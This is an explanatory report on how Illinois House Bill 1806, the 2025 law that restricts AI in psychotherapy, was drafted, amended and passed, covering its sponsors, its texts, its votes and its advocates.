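# How Illinois House Bill 1806, the 2025 law on AI in therapy, was drafted and passed

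## The bill, the people behind it and how Illinois makes a law

House Bill 1806 (HB 1806), formally the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, is a 2025 Illinois law that reserves psychotherapy for licensed professionals and limits how they may use artificial intelligence (AI). The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, bars individuals and companies from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for scheduling, billing and similar office work. AI may also help with tasks such as keeping therapy notes, but the client must agree in writing if the session is recorded or transcribed. The professional may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate with clients therapeutically, produce treatment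 plans that no professional reviews, or detect emotions. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

*Illinois Bans AI Therapy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, notes that Ash, a product its makers market as the first AI designed for therapy, stopped serving users in Illinois because of the law. Despite the bill's consequences for such products, the Illinois General Assembly's official status page, *HB1806* (2025), lists no votes against it in committee or on the floor of either chamber.

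### The people and offices involved

Rep. Bob Morgan, a Democrat from Deerfield, filed the bill and was its chief sponsor in the House. Morgan is a health care attorney and a former general counsel of the state's public health department, according to his official Illinois General Assembly page, *Bob Morgan (D)*. He also chaired the House Health Care Licenses Committee, where HB 1806 had its first test. Sen. Ram Villivalam, a Chicago Democrat, was the chief sponsor in the Senate.

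The proposal came from the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-IL), which describes itself as the state's largest membership association advocating for social workers. Kyle Hillman, its director of legislative affairs, spoke for it in public. The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR), which licenses therapists and enforces the Act, was also involved before it became law. In a statement carried by Southern Illinois Now, Hillman thanked the department for its "pivotal role in advising" on the law. Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed the bill on 1 August 2025.

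Morgan had a second AI bill in the same session, HB 35, which would have stopped health insurers from denying, reducing or ending coverage solely because of an AI system's output. A person with authority to override the system would have had to review such decisions. The bill's opponents were the Illinois Chamber of Commerce, American Health Insurance Professionals and the ACLU of Illinois, according to Jade Aubrey's March 2025 article on both bills for the news service Capitol News Illinois, *Democratic lawmaker grows concerned with use of AI in health care*. Ten groups supported HB 35, among them the Illinois State Medical Society and NASW-IL. The House passed it by 79 votes to 35, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 35* (2025), but the Senate did not vote on it. On 2 June 2025 it went back to the Senate committee that assigns bills, and it was still there in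 July 2026.

The bills had the same sponsor, session and broad subject. The absence of votes against HB 1806 therefore cannot mean that Illinois legislators generally agreed about regulating AI in health care, or that nobody cared to oppose Morgan's AI bills.

### Who could practice therapy before 2025

A state can regulate a profession by protecting its title or by controlling its practice. Title protection bars people without a license from calling themselves social workers, for example, but lets anyone do the work. Practice control bars people without a license from doing the work, whatever they call themselves. Before the Act, Illinois had a separate statute for each profession, and each statute mixed the two approaches differently.

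Marriage and family therapy is the clearest case of title protection, where a license is needed to use a professional title but not to do the work. The Illinois General Assembly's *225 ILCS 55/15*, a section of the statute on that profession, lets an unlicensed person perform marriage and family therapy as long as they do not claim to be a "licensed marriage and family therapist" or an associate one.

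The rules for social workers also mostly restrict the title rather than the work. In the wording that took effect in January 2025, the Illinois General Assembly's *225 ILCS 20/10* bars unlicensed people from claiming to be social workers, from using the title, and from offering services if the words "social work" describe the services or the person. The wider statute, the *Clinical Social Work and Social Work Practice Act*, sets a fine of up to $10,000 for anyone who "practices" as a social worker without a license, which could be read to cover the work itself. But it exempts "nonregulated professions" that deliver human services, provided their members avoid the title. A social worker who lost a license and set up as a life coach could have argued that this exemption applied.

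The legislature went further for counselors, at least on paper. The Illinois General Assembly's *Professional Counselor and Clinical Professional Counselor Licensing and Practice Act* regulates the practice itself by forbidding unlicensed people to provide professional counseling services, which it defines to include diagnosis and treatment planning. But it has nearly the same exemption as the social work statute: members of nonregulated professions may continue their work if they do not use the counselor titles. It is not obvious how much of the prohibition remains after that exemption.

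Psychology had the strictest rule. Illinois's *Clinical Psychologist Licensing Act* protects the title and also forbids anyone to practice clinical psychology without a license. It defines that practice as the independent evaluation, diagnosis and treatment of mental, emotional and behavioral disorders, including psychotherapy meant to prevent psychopathology or relieve a psychological disorder. The Act makes exceptions for clergy, self-help groups, not-for-profit organizations, government employees and people who hold another state license. It also exempts hypnotists, but only if they do not otherwise evaluate or treat disorders.

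NASW-IL's *Protect the Future of Mental Health*, a campaign page that asked social workers to write to their legislators, said HB 1806 would close a "loophole" that let unlicensed people, including clinicians who had lost their licenses, keep offering therapy. That is right about marriage and family therapy and largely right about social work, but too broad for Illinois law as a whole. A person who independently treated a psychological disorder without any license, and fell under none of the exceptions, was already breaking the psychology statute. NASW-IL also warns its members that assessing, diagnosing or treating people under a name like "life coach" requires a license, but that advice is undated and may describe the law after the Act.

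None of the four statutes dealt with software. The counselor statute defines a "person" to include a corporation, so a regulator could perhaps have pursued a company whose chatbot delivered counseling. But the company could have replied that it used no protected title, or that a program does not practice a profession. HB 1806 left little room for such arguments because it regulates therapy as a service, regardless of who offers it or what they call themselves. It dropped the general exemption for nonregulated professions and kept exceptions only for religious counseling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not purport to be therapy.

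The enforcement clause, by contrast, repeats provisions of the existing social work and counselor statutes in nearly the same words: the maximum penalty of $10,000, the hearing before IDFPR, the 60 days to pay and the power to investigate any "actual, alleged, or suspected" offense. In form, then, the bill was the kind of licensing statute Illinois legislators had passed many times, but with rules about AI.

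### From filing to signature

A House bill begins when a representative files it with the clerk, who gives it a number. The clerk reads the title aloud, which counts as the first of three readings that the state constitution requires in each chamber, and the bill goes to the Rules Committee. The majority party controls that committee, which decides whether the bill gets a hearing and in which subject committee. Bills that miss a deadline return to Rules, and most of those go no further. According to the Illinois General Assembly's page on Morgan, HB 1804 and HB 1805, which he also sponsored, both went back to Rules in the spring of 2025.

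The subject committee hears the sponsor and any witnesses, may amend the text, and votes on whether to recommend it. A recommendation to pass is worded "do pass" or "do pass as amended". The bill then returns to the full House for second reading, when members can amend it on the floor, and third reading, when they debate it and take the final vote. Passage requires 60 of 118 votes in the House and 30 of 59 in the Senate, a majority of all seats regardless of how many members are present.

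Many entries in the official record carry the words "short debate", a calendar category that limits the time for argument on the floor. Bills in this category can still be controversial. HB 35, for example, was on short debate at both second and third reading, and 35 members voted against it.

The Senate repeats the process, with its Assignments Committee doing the job of the House Rules Committee. If senators change the text, the House must vote on their changes. A vote to accept them is called concurrence, and it is the House's last vote on the bill before it goes to the governor. If the House refuses, the Senate can withdraw its changes or the two chambers can negotiate. Most of this happens in a rush at the end of May, because a bill that passes later needs a three-fifths majority in each chamber to take effect before the following June.

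The legislature then has 30 days to send the bill to the governor, who has 60 calendar days to sign it, veto it or return it with proposed changes. If the governor does nothing in that time, the bill becomes law without a signature.

The official record gives each roll call as three numbers. The House's concurrence vote on HB 1806 is listed as 112-000-001, meaning 112 members voted yes, none voted no and one voted "present". A present vote takes no side, but only yes votes count toward the 60 needed to pass. The figures leave out members who were absent or did not vote, and here they cover only 113 of the 118 House seats. It is more accurate to say that nobody voted against HB 1806 than that every vote on it was unanimous.

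The absence of no votes is also weak evidence of enthusiasm, because members vote yes on many measures they have no reason to fight. The Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2025), for the session of 9 April, records a vote of 115 to 0, with none voting "present", on a resolution congratulating a school board member on her retirement.

A witness slip is a form on which a person or an organisation tells a committee that they support a bill, oppose it or take no position. The signer can ask to testify or just leave the position on record. Slips are a good guide to which organised groups took a side, but not to public opinion, because anyone may file one and an association can ask its members to do so in bulk.

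NASW-IL calls HB 1806 "an initiative of NASW-IL", which in Illinois means that the chapter proposed the bill and found legislators to sponsor it. It was not a ballot initiative of the kind that voters decide in states such as California. The term does not show who wrote the bill's text. The file number of the Legislative Reference Bureau, the state's professional drafting office, appears on every page of the bill as introduced, but an outside group may bring the Bureau anything from a rough idea to a finished draft.

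### Three kinds of evidence

The successive texts of the bill are the strongest evidence of how it was made. A comparison of the version Morgan filed, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025), with the signed Act shows which words changed. For example, the filed version included physicians in its list of licensed professionals, but the Act expressly excludes them. The two texts don't show who asked for that change, or whether it was a concession to physicians or a restriction on them.

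The official record of hearings and votes gives dates, sponsors and tallies that there is little reason to doubt, but it has the least detail at the points where the text changed. The House committee adopted both of its amendments by voice vote, in which members call out together and the clerk records no names. Even a full roll call doesn't show why legislators voted as they did or whether they had read the bill.

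The reasons behind these events have to come from the participants and the press. Most of the participants who spoke had wanted the bill to pass, and many of their statements date from after it had passed. Hillman's praise of IDFPR, for instance, comes from IDFPR's own press release. Reporters were less involved in the events but worked quickly. Aubrey wrote that the bill would prohibit professionals from using AI to assist in providing support in therapy sessions, but the Act allows such support and requires the client's consent if the session is recorded or transcribed. The mistake may have come from the legislature's online summary of the second House amendment, which also omits the consent exception.

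## What the successive texts of the bill show

Three amendments turned the bill that Morgan filed into the Act that Pritzker signed. Morgan filed two of them in the House, and Villivalam filed the third in the Senate. The amendments added most of the detailed rules on AI but hardly changed the central prohibition.

### The bill as filed

Morgan's original text of the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025) ran to six pages. Its main clause already reserved therapy for licensed professionals and applied to any "individual, corporation, or entity". It defined therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioral health. The word "improve" makes that definition very broad, since it could cover coaching or a mood app as well as treatment for a disorder.

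A separate clause allowed the professionals to use AI only for "administrative or supplementary support", a single category that ranged from billing to therapy notes. It held them fully responsible for the AI's output and its use of data.

The clause also put three limits on what a professional could let AI do, some stricter than others. AI could not make "independent" therapeutic decisions, which seems to leave a professional free to consider its output when deciding. It could not draft a treatment plan unless the professional reviewed and approved it. And it could not "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication", even with supervision or the client's agreement. Therapeutic communication included offering reassurance or empathy to a person in distress, so a therapist who set up a chatbot to comfort clients between sessions would probably have broken the rule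 under every version of the bill, even if they read each message afterward.

The $10,000 maximum penalty was already there, with IDFPR setting the amount according to the harm done and the circumstances. So were the three exemptions, each with its own conditions:

- Religious counseling, if it was explicitly faith-based and the counselor did not present it as clinical care.
- Peer support, meaning non-clinical encouragement and guidance from "individuals with lived experience" of mental illness or of recovery from substance use.
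- Self-help materials and educational resources that were open to the public and did not purport to offer therapy.

A chatbot has no lived experience, so its maker could not easily rely on the peer support exemption. Software companies could more easily use the self-help exemption because it depends partly on how they describe their products. No version of the bill made clear whether a program that holds a conversation counts as "materials" under that exemption.

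The filed bill did not define AI. Nor did it require professionals to tell clients that they were using it.

### The House amendments

Morgan's first amendment replaced the whole text of the bill. According to the official summary on the Illinois General Assembly's *Therapy Resources Oversight* (2025), it defined "artificial intelligence" and "consent", added rules on permitted uses of AI, barred AI from detecting emotions or mental states, made therapy records confidential and removed behavior analysts from the list of licensed professionals. The summary also lists unspecified "conforming and other changes".

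The details appear in the engrossed bill, the official text that combines the original bill with the amendments the House adopted. LegiPlex's *Illinois House Bill HB1806 Compare Versions* shows the two texts side by side. Any new wording that did not come from the second amendment must have come from the first, because the Illinois House of Representatives' *House Journal* (2025) for 18 March records no other House amendments.

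The new definition of AI clearly covered both chatbots and transcription tools. It applied to any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It expressly included generative AI, which produces text, images or audio in response to a prompt.

The consent rule applied when someone recorded or transcribed a session. Before using AI for support work connected with that session, the professional had to tell the client so in writing, state the specific purpose, and get the client's written agreement, which the client could later withdraw. Accepting broad terms of use or signing a long intake form that mentioned AI among unrelated matters did not count as consent, and neither did closing a pop-up.

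The ban on detecting "emotions or mental states" had no exception for consent or professional review. It clearly covered software that infers sadness from a client's voice. But another part of the bill let AI analyze anonymized data to "track client progress". Progress in therapy often means a change in mood, so software used for this permitted purpose could arguably violate the ban.

The confidentiality clause covered every record that a licensed professional keeps and every communication between that professional and a person seeking therapy, whether or not AI was involved. It allowed disclosure only as "required" by the state's existing mental health confidentiality law. It did not protect what people tell a chatbot that no licensed professional runs.

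Behavior analysts no longer appeared on the list, but it still ended with a catch-all for "any other professional authorized by this State" to provide therapy, so an analyst could qualify if another Illinois law gave that authority. If no law did, the change left analysts worse off, because the bill's definition of therapy included services to improve behavioral health.

The second amendment came a week after the first and was much shorter. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 1806* (2025) split "administrative or supplementary support" into two categories. Scheduling, billing and drafting messages about logistics became administrative support. Keeping client records and therapy notes, analyzing anonymized data and finding referrals became supplementary support.

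The split mattered because another edit in the same document deleted the words "administrative or" from the consent rule. Under the first amendment to the bill, a therapist who recorded sessions apparently needed the client's consent even to have AI prepare an invoice. After the second amendment, the rule covered only supplementary support.

The split between administrative and supplementary support was not entirely clear. Administrative tasks must "not involve communication", yet the examples include managing appointment reminders, which are hard to send without communicating. This probably matters little in practice, because supplementary support covers any other supporting task that does not involve therapeutic communication. A reminder system that failed the first definition would most likely meet the second, and the therapist would then need consent only if someone recorded or transcribed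 the session.

### The words about Internet-based AI

The words "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence" appear in the Act's main prohibition but not in the filed bill. They are in the engrossed bill but not in the second amendment, so the first amendment must have added them. The official summary of that amendment does not mention them, although they are the main prohibition's only reference to AI.

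They probably did not extend the prohibition. The filed bill already applied to corporations and other entities and required a licensed individual to conduct any therapy they offered. A company selling sessions with an AI therapist would not have met that requirement. The purpose clause, which no amendment changed, also listed "unregulated artificial intelligence systems" among the things the bill would protect consumers from. "Including" normally introduces an example of something a rule already covers.

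The addition made some defenses harder. Under the filed text, a company could have argued that it supplied software rather than therapy, or that only a person can "provide" a service. Those arguments are much weaker against a clause that describes therapy offered through AI. The phrase could also lead a company to argue that a program running entirely on a user's phone is not "Internet-based", but the general words of the prohibition would still cover the program if the company offered therapy with it.

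### The Senate amendment

The Senate's changes to the bill took up eight lines. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 1806* replaced the House's 19-line definition of AI with a reference to the one in the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's anti-discrimination law. It also changed "artificial intelligence system" to "artificial intelligence" in the clause on what professionals may not let AI do.

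The change of definition made almost no difference to what counts as AI. The Illinois General Assembly's *775 ILCS 5/2-101*, the relevant section of the Human Rights Act, defines AI in nearly the same words as the definition the Senate removed. One of the few differences is "physical or virtual environments" in place of the House's "real or virtual environments".

The cross-reference had two side effects, however. If legislators revise the definition for the sake of employment law, which that part of the Human Rights Act covers, they may also change the therapy law. The cross-reference also left a five-month gap, because the therapy law took effect on 1 August 2025 but the law that added the AI definition to the Human Rights Act did not take effect until 1 January 2026. A company facing a penalty for something it did in those months could have argued that the therapy law's key term had no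 legal meaning yet. IDFPR could have given the good reply that the legislature had already enacted the definition and that there was no doubt which one the therapy law meant.

The House text defined "artificial intelligence", but its restrictions referred to "an artificial intelligence system", which it did not define. The Senate dropped "system" from the restrictions, apparently only to make the wording match the definition. The Act's purpose clause and its rules on permitted use still refer to systems.

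### A social worker who uses AI for notes

Every version of the bill listed licensed clinical social workers among the professionals who could provide therapy. But the duties of a social worker who used an AI tool to transcribe a session and draft the notes changed considerably between versions.

The filed bill would not have required a therapist to tell a client that she was using AI to draft therapy notes. The bill named these notes as an example of permitted support. She would have been responsible for any errors in the notes and for what happened to the data, and she would have had to review and approve any treatment plan in the draft.

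The first House amendment added the consent requirement. A therapist would have to explain in writing that she would use AI and why, and get the client's written agreement before using it. Even with consent, she could not lawfully use AI to detect a client's mental state. A tool could probably transcribe a client's statement that he felt anxious, since it would only be recording his words. If it inferred from his tone that he was depressed and put that in the notes, it would probably be detecting a mental state.

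The second amendment classed a therapist's use of AI for notes as supplementary support, which still required consent. The only change for her was that she could use AI for billing and scheduling without asking for consent. The Senate amendment's new definition of AI did not affect her, because her tool met both the old definition and the new one.

The Act's consent rule applies only if someone records or transcribes the session, so it protects clients less fully than it might seem to. A therapist who typed rough notes from memory afterward and had AI turn them into a clinical record would not need the client's consent under this rule, even though the tool might handle equally sensitive information.

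### Psychiatrists

Psychiatrists are physicians, so the filed bill would have let them offer therapy under the same limits on AI as social workers. The first House amendment kept physicians on the list of covered professionals, so the new rules on consent and emotion detection would have applied to them too.

The second amendment removed physicians from the list by deleting their entry and adding "except for a physician" to the catch-all at the end, so that it would not cover them. An earlier edit had deleted the entry for behavior analysts without adding a similar exception.

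This appears to free psychiatrists from the limits on AI, because those limits apply only to a "licensed professional". A psychiatrist can have AI transcribe a session without following the Act's consent procedure, although other privacy and medical laws still apply. An advanced practice psychiatric nurse in the same office has to follow the consent procedure, because that profession is still on the list.

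However, the main prohibition uses the same term. It allows only a "licensed professional" to conduct therapy, and physicians are neither covered by that term nor mentioned in the Act's exemptions. Since therapy includes diagnosing and treating mental health problems, a literal reading would stop psychiatrists from doing their ordinary work. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this, and a court would probably avoid that result by reading the Act together with the laws that license physicians. Legislators more likely meant to leave physicians out of the bill altogether, which an extra line in the list of exemptions would have done more clearly.

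Even on the generous reading, the law might limit how psychiatrists use AI. If a psychiatrist offered the public a chatbot that delivered therapy on its own, the main prohibition could still apply, because neither a physician nor a licensed professional would be conducting the therapy.

### What stayed the same

Apart from the eight added words, the Act's main prohibition is the one Morgan filed. The $10,000 maximum penalty, the procedure for imposing it, the three exemptions, and the definitions of therapy and therapeutic communication did not change. No version expressly gave clients a right to sue, so enforcement rested with IDFPR throughout.

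The amendments placed most of the new duties on licensed professionals but also gave them the clearest relief, the narrower consent rule. Physicians were apparently exempt from the AI rules entirely. Companies that wanted to sell AI therapy without a licensed professional gained nothing. No amendment exempted them, allowed them to operate with warnings or disclosures, or lowered the penalty.

The texts do not show who asked for changes. Morgan filed the second House amendment, but the idea for it could have come from a medical society, IDFPR, NASW-IL or his own staff.

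### The Act after signing

The Illinois General Assembly's copy of the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025) in the state's compiled statutes, as of 30 December 2025, lists Public Act 104-54 as its only source. An amendment in force would normally appear there as a second source, so the wording that Pritzker signed was still the law at the end of 2025.

At least one later bill in the Illinois General Assembly would amend the Act, adding a Section 20.1 with a limited exemption for "bona fide clinical research" at academic medical centers. The Act has no exception for research, and the bill's sponsors evidently thought that a hospital testing AI-assisted therapy might need one. The 2025 copy of the statute doesn't show whether that bill became law, so anyone planning such a trial in December 2026 would need to check.

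The Act does not direct IDFPR to write detailed rules, though the department may have power to do so under other laws. In September 2025, the month after the Act took effect, IDFPR's *Proposed Changes & Updates to Acts & Rules* listed pending proposals that included rules on barbering and cemeteries, but that list is too early to show which rules exist in December 2026. If there are no rules on the subject, therapists have only the Act's wording to rely on when deciding whether software that flags a client's worsening mood is tracking progress or detecting a mental state.

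## What the official record of hearings and votes shows

HB 1806 took six months to get from filing to signature, and legislators held six recorded votes on it along the way. Nobody voted no in any of them. The totals come from the Illinois General Assembly's status page:

| Date in 2025 | Who voted | What they decided | Yes | No | Present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | House Health Care Licenses Committee | To approve the amended bill | 14 | 0 | 0 |
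| 7 April | House | To pass it | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 May | Senate Executive Committee | To approve it with a Senate amendment | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 22 May | Senate | To pass it | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| 29 May | House Health Care Licenses Committee | To recommend accepting the Senate amendment | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 May | House | To accept the Senate amendment | 112 | 0 | 1 |

### From filing to the House floor

Morgan filed the bill on 27 January. It went to the Rules Committee the next day and moved on 25 February to the Health Care Licenses Committee, which Morgan chaired.

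Morgan filed the first amendment on 28 February and the second, which dropped physicians from the list of licensed professionals, on 7 March. The committee adopted both on 12 March and approved the amended bill the same day. That left five days for anyone to comment on the change for physicians.

Both amendments existed before the committee met on 12 March, so Morgan must have decided on the changes, alone or with others, before any members or witnesses spoke that day. The status page does not summarize the committee's discussion.

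### The House debate of 7 April

The House first passed HB 1806 in the last week for sending its own bills to the Senate. Morgan had presided over much of the sitting on the day of the vote, but Rep. Marcus Evans was in the chair when Morgan presented the bill.

In the Illinois House of Representatives transcript, Morgan says that more and more people are looking for behavioral health services online, and that AI is getting between them and their providers. Morgan says the bill would protect licensed professionals from "bots out there pretending to be providing behavioral health care", and that he knows of no opposition.

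Two Republicans asked questions. One of them, Patrick Windhorst, who questioned the sponsors of many bills that day, called HB 1806 "a fairly expansive act" and asked how the state would enforce it. Morgan said IDFPR would step in, as it already did when people pretended to be licensed health professionals. Windhorst noted that the civil penalties applied to companies as well as individuals, and Morgan said he believed they were identical to existing ones. Windhorst then asked where IDFPR and the Illinois State Medical Society stood, and Morgan said both supported the bill.

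Ryan Spain asked which uses of AI in health care the bill covered. Morgan confirmed that it covered AI acting as a provider. It did not cover insurers' use of AI to deny claims or to decide whether to approve treatment in advance, which Morgan hoped to address in a separate bill. Spain said AI had already caused providers difficulties with insurance, and thanked Morgan for bringing HB 1806 forward. The House then passed the bill.

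Morgan's answers made the bill sound narrower than it was. He called it partly "a disclosure bill" and described enforcement against people who falsely present themselves as therapists. A member who knew the bill only from this exchange could have thought that a company could comply by disclosing that its therapist was a machine, but the main prohibition covers the service itself, even with that disclosure.

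Nobody mentioned the consent rule, the ban on detecting emotions or the other limits on how therapists use AI. Nobody asked what would happen to people who were already using AI for therapy, or whether the bill would leave some of them without help.

In the House, 105 members voted on HB 1806, one fewer than the 106 who voted on each of the bills immediately before and after it. The House had counted 108 members present at the start of the day, but members came and went during the sitting. Members miss votes for many reasons, so neither difference shows that anyone abstained in protest.

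### The Senate

The bill reached the Senate on 8 April, and Villivalam became its chief sponsor there the same day. On 23 April it went to the Executive Committee, which handles many subjects, including local government and transportation. Villivalam filed the Senate amendment on 1 May. The committee adopted it on 15 May and approved the bill.

The Illinois Senate's *Senate Transcript* (2025) records only a few lines of debate before the full Senate's vote. On 22 May, Villivalam said in one sentence that the bill created the Act and "provides guidelines for professionals who use artificial intelligence in their practice". He added, "I know of no opposition", and asked for a yes vote, and nobody else spoke.

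Villivalam's one-sentence description was accurate, but it left out the bill's main prohibition, which applies to companies that offer therapy without a professional. House members had heard that the bill was aimed at bots, but a senator who relied on Villivalam's description would have heard only about rules for professionals.

HB 1806 received 56 votes, two fewer than the bills immediately before and after it, so at least two senators who were voting around that time did not vote on it. They may have had doubts or simply missed the vote. Earlier in the sitting, one senator asked the record to show a yes vote on another bill after being "momentarily distracted" by a colleague.

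### The House's second vote and the one "present"

The Senate had changed the text, so the bill had to go back to the House. Morgan filed a motion to concur on 23 May. The Rules Committee sent the motion to the Health Care Licenses Committee on 28 May, which recommended it the next day. On 30 May the House concurred by 112 votes to 0, with one member voting "present".

On 30 May the House voted on whether to accept the Senate's amendment, which mainly changed the source of the definition of AI. But this was also the House's last vote on the bill, so a member with doubts about the bill as a whole had a reason to register them then.

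The status page gives only the total, so it does not show which member voted "present" or why. The House's roll call by name would identify the member, but not necessarily the reason. Members sometimes vote "present" because of a conflict of interest, or because they have reservations but don't want to vote no.

A single "present" vote is not unusual, even on a bill that nobody opposes. On 7 April the House passed a bill on the resale of restaurant reservations and another on savings accounts for people with disabilities, each with one "present" vote and none against. The "present" vote on HB 1806 is therefore not enough on its own to show a protest against regulating AI.

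The first five recorded votes were therefore unanimous in the strict sense, and only the last was not.

### The 1 June deadline and the governor's signature

The bill was written from the start to take effect immediately, which depended partly on its passing by the end of May. Under Article IV, Section 10 of the Illinois Constitution, if it had passed later, it would have needed the votes of three-fifths of each chamber (71 representatives and 36 senators) to take effect before June 2026.

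A bill counts as passed when the legislature takes its final vote on it. For HB 1806, that was the House's concurrence vote on 30 May, a day before the deadline.

The deadline mattered less for HB 1806 than it would have for a contested bill, because both chambers had given it far more than a three-fifths majority. If the last vote had been in June with the same support, the Act could still have taken effect in 2025.

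The legislature sent the bill to Pritzker on 24 June, 25 days after the final vote. He signed it 38 days later, on 1 August, and it took effect that day. Without the clause on immediate effect, it would have taken effect on 1 January 2026, the usual date for a bill passed in May. Companies had no grace period after the signing, although they could have read the bill's final wording nine weeks earlier.

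### The sponsors and their party

Nineteen legislators sponsored the bill, 11 in the House and eight in the Senate. All were Democrats, although the status page does not give their parties.

In the House, Michael Crawford joined Morgan as chief co-sponsor on 19 February. Gregg Johnson, Aarón Ortíz and Katie Stuart signed on before the committee vote, followed by Nabeela Syed, Janet Yang Rohr and Anne Stava before the House passed the bill. Lisa Davis, Camille Lilly and Hoan Huynh added their names after it went to the Senate.

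Villivalam's co-sponsors before the Senate vote were Mary Edly-Allen, Robert Martwick, Karina Villa, Robert Peters and Mark Walker. Celina Villanueva joined five days after that vote, and Mike Simmons joined on 9 June, after both chambers had finished with the bill. Co-sponsorship is therefore evidence that a senator supported the bill, but not that they helped write it.

The votes were bipartisan. Democrats held 78 seats in the House and 40 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted yes each time, at least 27 Republicans must have supported the bill in the House on 7 April, 16 in the Senate on 22 May and 34 in the House on 30 May.

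"Bipartisan" describes the support for HB 1806 better than it describes the bill's sponsorship. Republican co-sponsors were generally not hard to find. On the day the Senate passed HB 1806, it also passed a Villivalam bill on hazardous chemicals in firefighters' gear that had a Republican, Neil Anderson, as chief co-sponsor. The status page does not show whether Morgan or Villivalam asked any Republicans to sponsor HB 1806, or whether any declined.

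### Whether any organized group opposed the bill

The status page does not list witness slips, so it doesn't show which groups registered for or against the bill at each committee stage. The best substitute is what legislators said on the floor.

Both chief sponsors said they knew of no opposition. In Springfield, that phrase usually refers to outside groups' positions and is a poor guide to how legislators will vote. On 7 April, a House sponsor of a state purchasing bill said nobody had "slipped in opposition" to one of its main provisions, meaning no one had filed a witness slip against the bill on that ground, but 29 members voted against it. In the Senate on 22 May, the sponsor of an insurance bill said she knew of no opposition, and 10 senators voted against it.

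A sponsor also has an interest in telling colleagues that nobody objects. Windhorst's questions are more persuasive evidence, because he had no such interest and came to the floor with notes on who opposed which bills. Later on 7 April, he told the sponsor of a plastic pollution bill that, according to his side's information, two industry groups opposed it. The Illinois House of Representatives transcript for 30 May shows that he raised a state department's objection to a proposed task force on gun violence.

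On HB 1806, Windhorst asked about two organizations and named no opponents. If a major trade association or technology company had registered against the bill by then, he would probably have known and said so. That he named none is weaker evidence about the Senate stage, where nobody asked about any group's position.

The House committee had already removed physicians from the bill that the Medical Society supported. The society may have asked for that change in return for its support, but Morgan did not say so, and Windhorst did not ask whether its position had changed.

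### Why there was so little debate

The House's other votes on 7 April suggest that legislators were not ready to approve just any limit on AI. Minutes after passing HB 1806, members voted on a bill to stop community colleges from replacing instructors with AI. Its sponsor also knew of no opposition, and nobody spoke against it, but 17 members voted no and one voted "present". Most of those 17 had presumably just voted for HB 1806. They were willing to oppose a restriction on AI without debate, so their support for HB 1806 probably means they agreed with it or at least did not mind it.

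Several Republicans were wary of giving IDFPR more work. On the day of the Senate vote, Sen. Sue Rezin objected to a bill that would have the department regulate cryptocurrency kiosks. She thought its maximum fine of $25,000 was excessive and disliked leaving so many details to the department's rules. The bill passed 39 to 19. Sen. Steve McClure then criticized IDFPR's competence during a debate on whether it should collect more information from license applicants, and 19 senators voted against that bill too. In the House on 30 May, Rep. Dan Ugaste argued that the department did not need more work and voted against another cryptocurrency bill.

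Legislators could have raised similar objections to HB 1806, because it gave IDFPR new duties and allowed fines of up to $10,000 for each violation. No senator did so on the floor, and in the House, Windhorst asked about enforcement but did not object to it.

Comparing the bills suggests several plausible reasons for the difference, though no legislator gave any of them. IDFPR already licensed therapists, whereas regulating cryptocurrency was new to it. The fines in HB 1806 were smaller and, as Morgan pointed out, familiar. An established industry also negotiated over the terms of the cryptocurrency bills, while no one mentioned an AI therapy company in the April or May floor debates on HB 1806.

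Morgan's position may also have helped, since he chaired the committee that handled the bill and belonged to the House Democratic leadership. But 35 members voted against his insurance bill in the same session, so his position alone cannot explain why nobody voted against this one.

The short debates also don't show that legislators voted without knowing what was in the bill. Windhorst referred to about a dozen bullet points, apparently from a summary in front of him, so he at least knew that the bill did more than Morgan had described. He gave no reason for voting yes. He may have agreed with all of it, or he may have voted for it because IDFPR and the Medical Society, both of which he asked about, supported it.

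## What participants and the press say about who wrote the bill and why

Morgan and NASW-IL agree that social workers proposed HB 1806, but it is less clear who drafted it. Several of the supporters' stories about harm from AI were weaker evidence for the bill than the supporters suggested.

### Who proposed the bill and who drafted it

In Marketplace's public radio story *New Illinois law restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy* (1 September 2025), Morgan said the bill began less than a year earlier, when a group of social workers asked him to look into AI therapy bots. They must therefore have approached him between about September 2024 and 27 January 2025, when he filed the bill.

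Morgan came to the subject through the social workers and also through a 2024 joint hearing on AI in health insurance, held by his committee and the House Insurance Committee. StateScoop's *Illinois bans AI from providing mental health services* reports that he warned at the hearing that AI would soon outpace "our structures and our systems".

There are two accounts of who drafted the bill. Marketplace's reporter wrote that Morgan "got to work drafting a bill" after hearing from the social workers. But Open Minds' speaker biography, *Kyle Hillman, MA, CAE, CMM, CMP*, credits Hillman with having "authored" the bans on AI therapists in Illinois and Nevada. Neither is strong evidence about who wrote particular clauses, because reporters often describe a sponsor as drafting a bill that staff or an outside group wrote, and speakers usually supply or approve their own biographies. "Authored" could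 also mean devising the policy rather than writing the text.

The bill's name is better evidence that NASW-IL contributed to the text. Its initials spell WOPR, the name of the supercomputer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*. "We named the bill after WOPR", Hillman said in NASW-IL's press release of 30 May 2025. The full name was already in the version Morgan filed, so if Hillman is right, NASW-IL supplied at least those words by the end of January. The initials were probably chosen first, since "Psychological Resources" is an odd description of therapy.

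Hillman also runs NASW's Nevada chapter, which promoted a similar bill that spring. That bill, the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), or AB 406, dates from 11 March, six weeks after Morgan filed HB 1806. The legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Education* (2025) record that on 7 May a senator asked whether the bill had been a template in any other state. Hillman said yes, pointed to Illinois, and added that a Republican legislator had introduced it in Louisiana.

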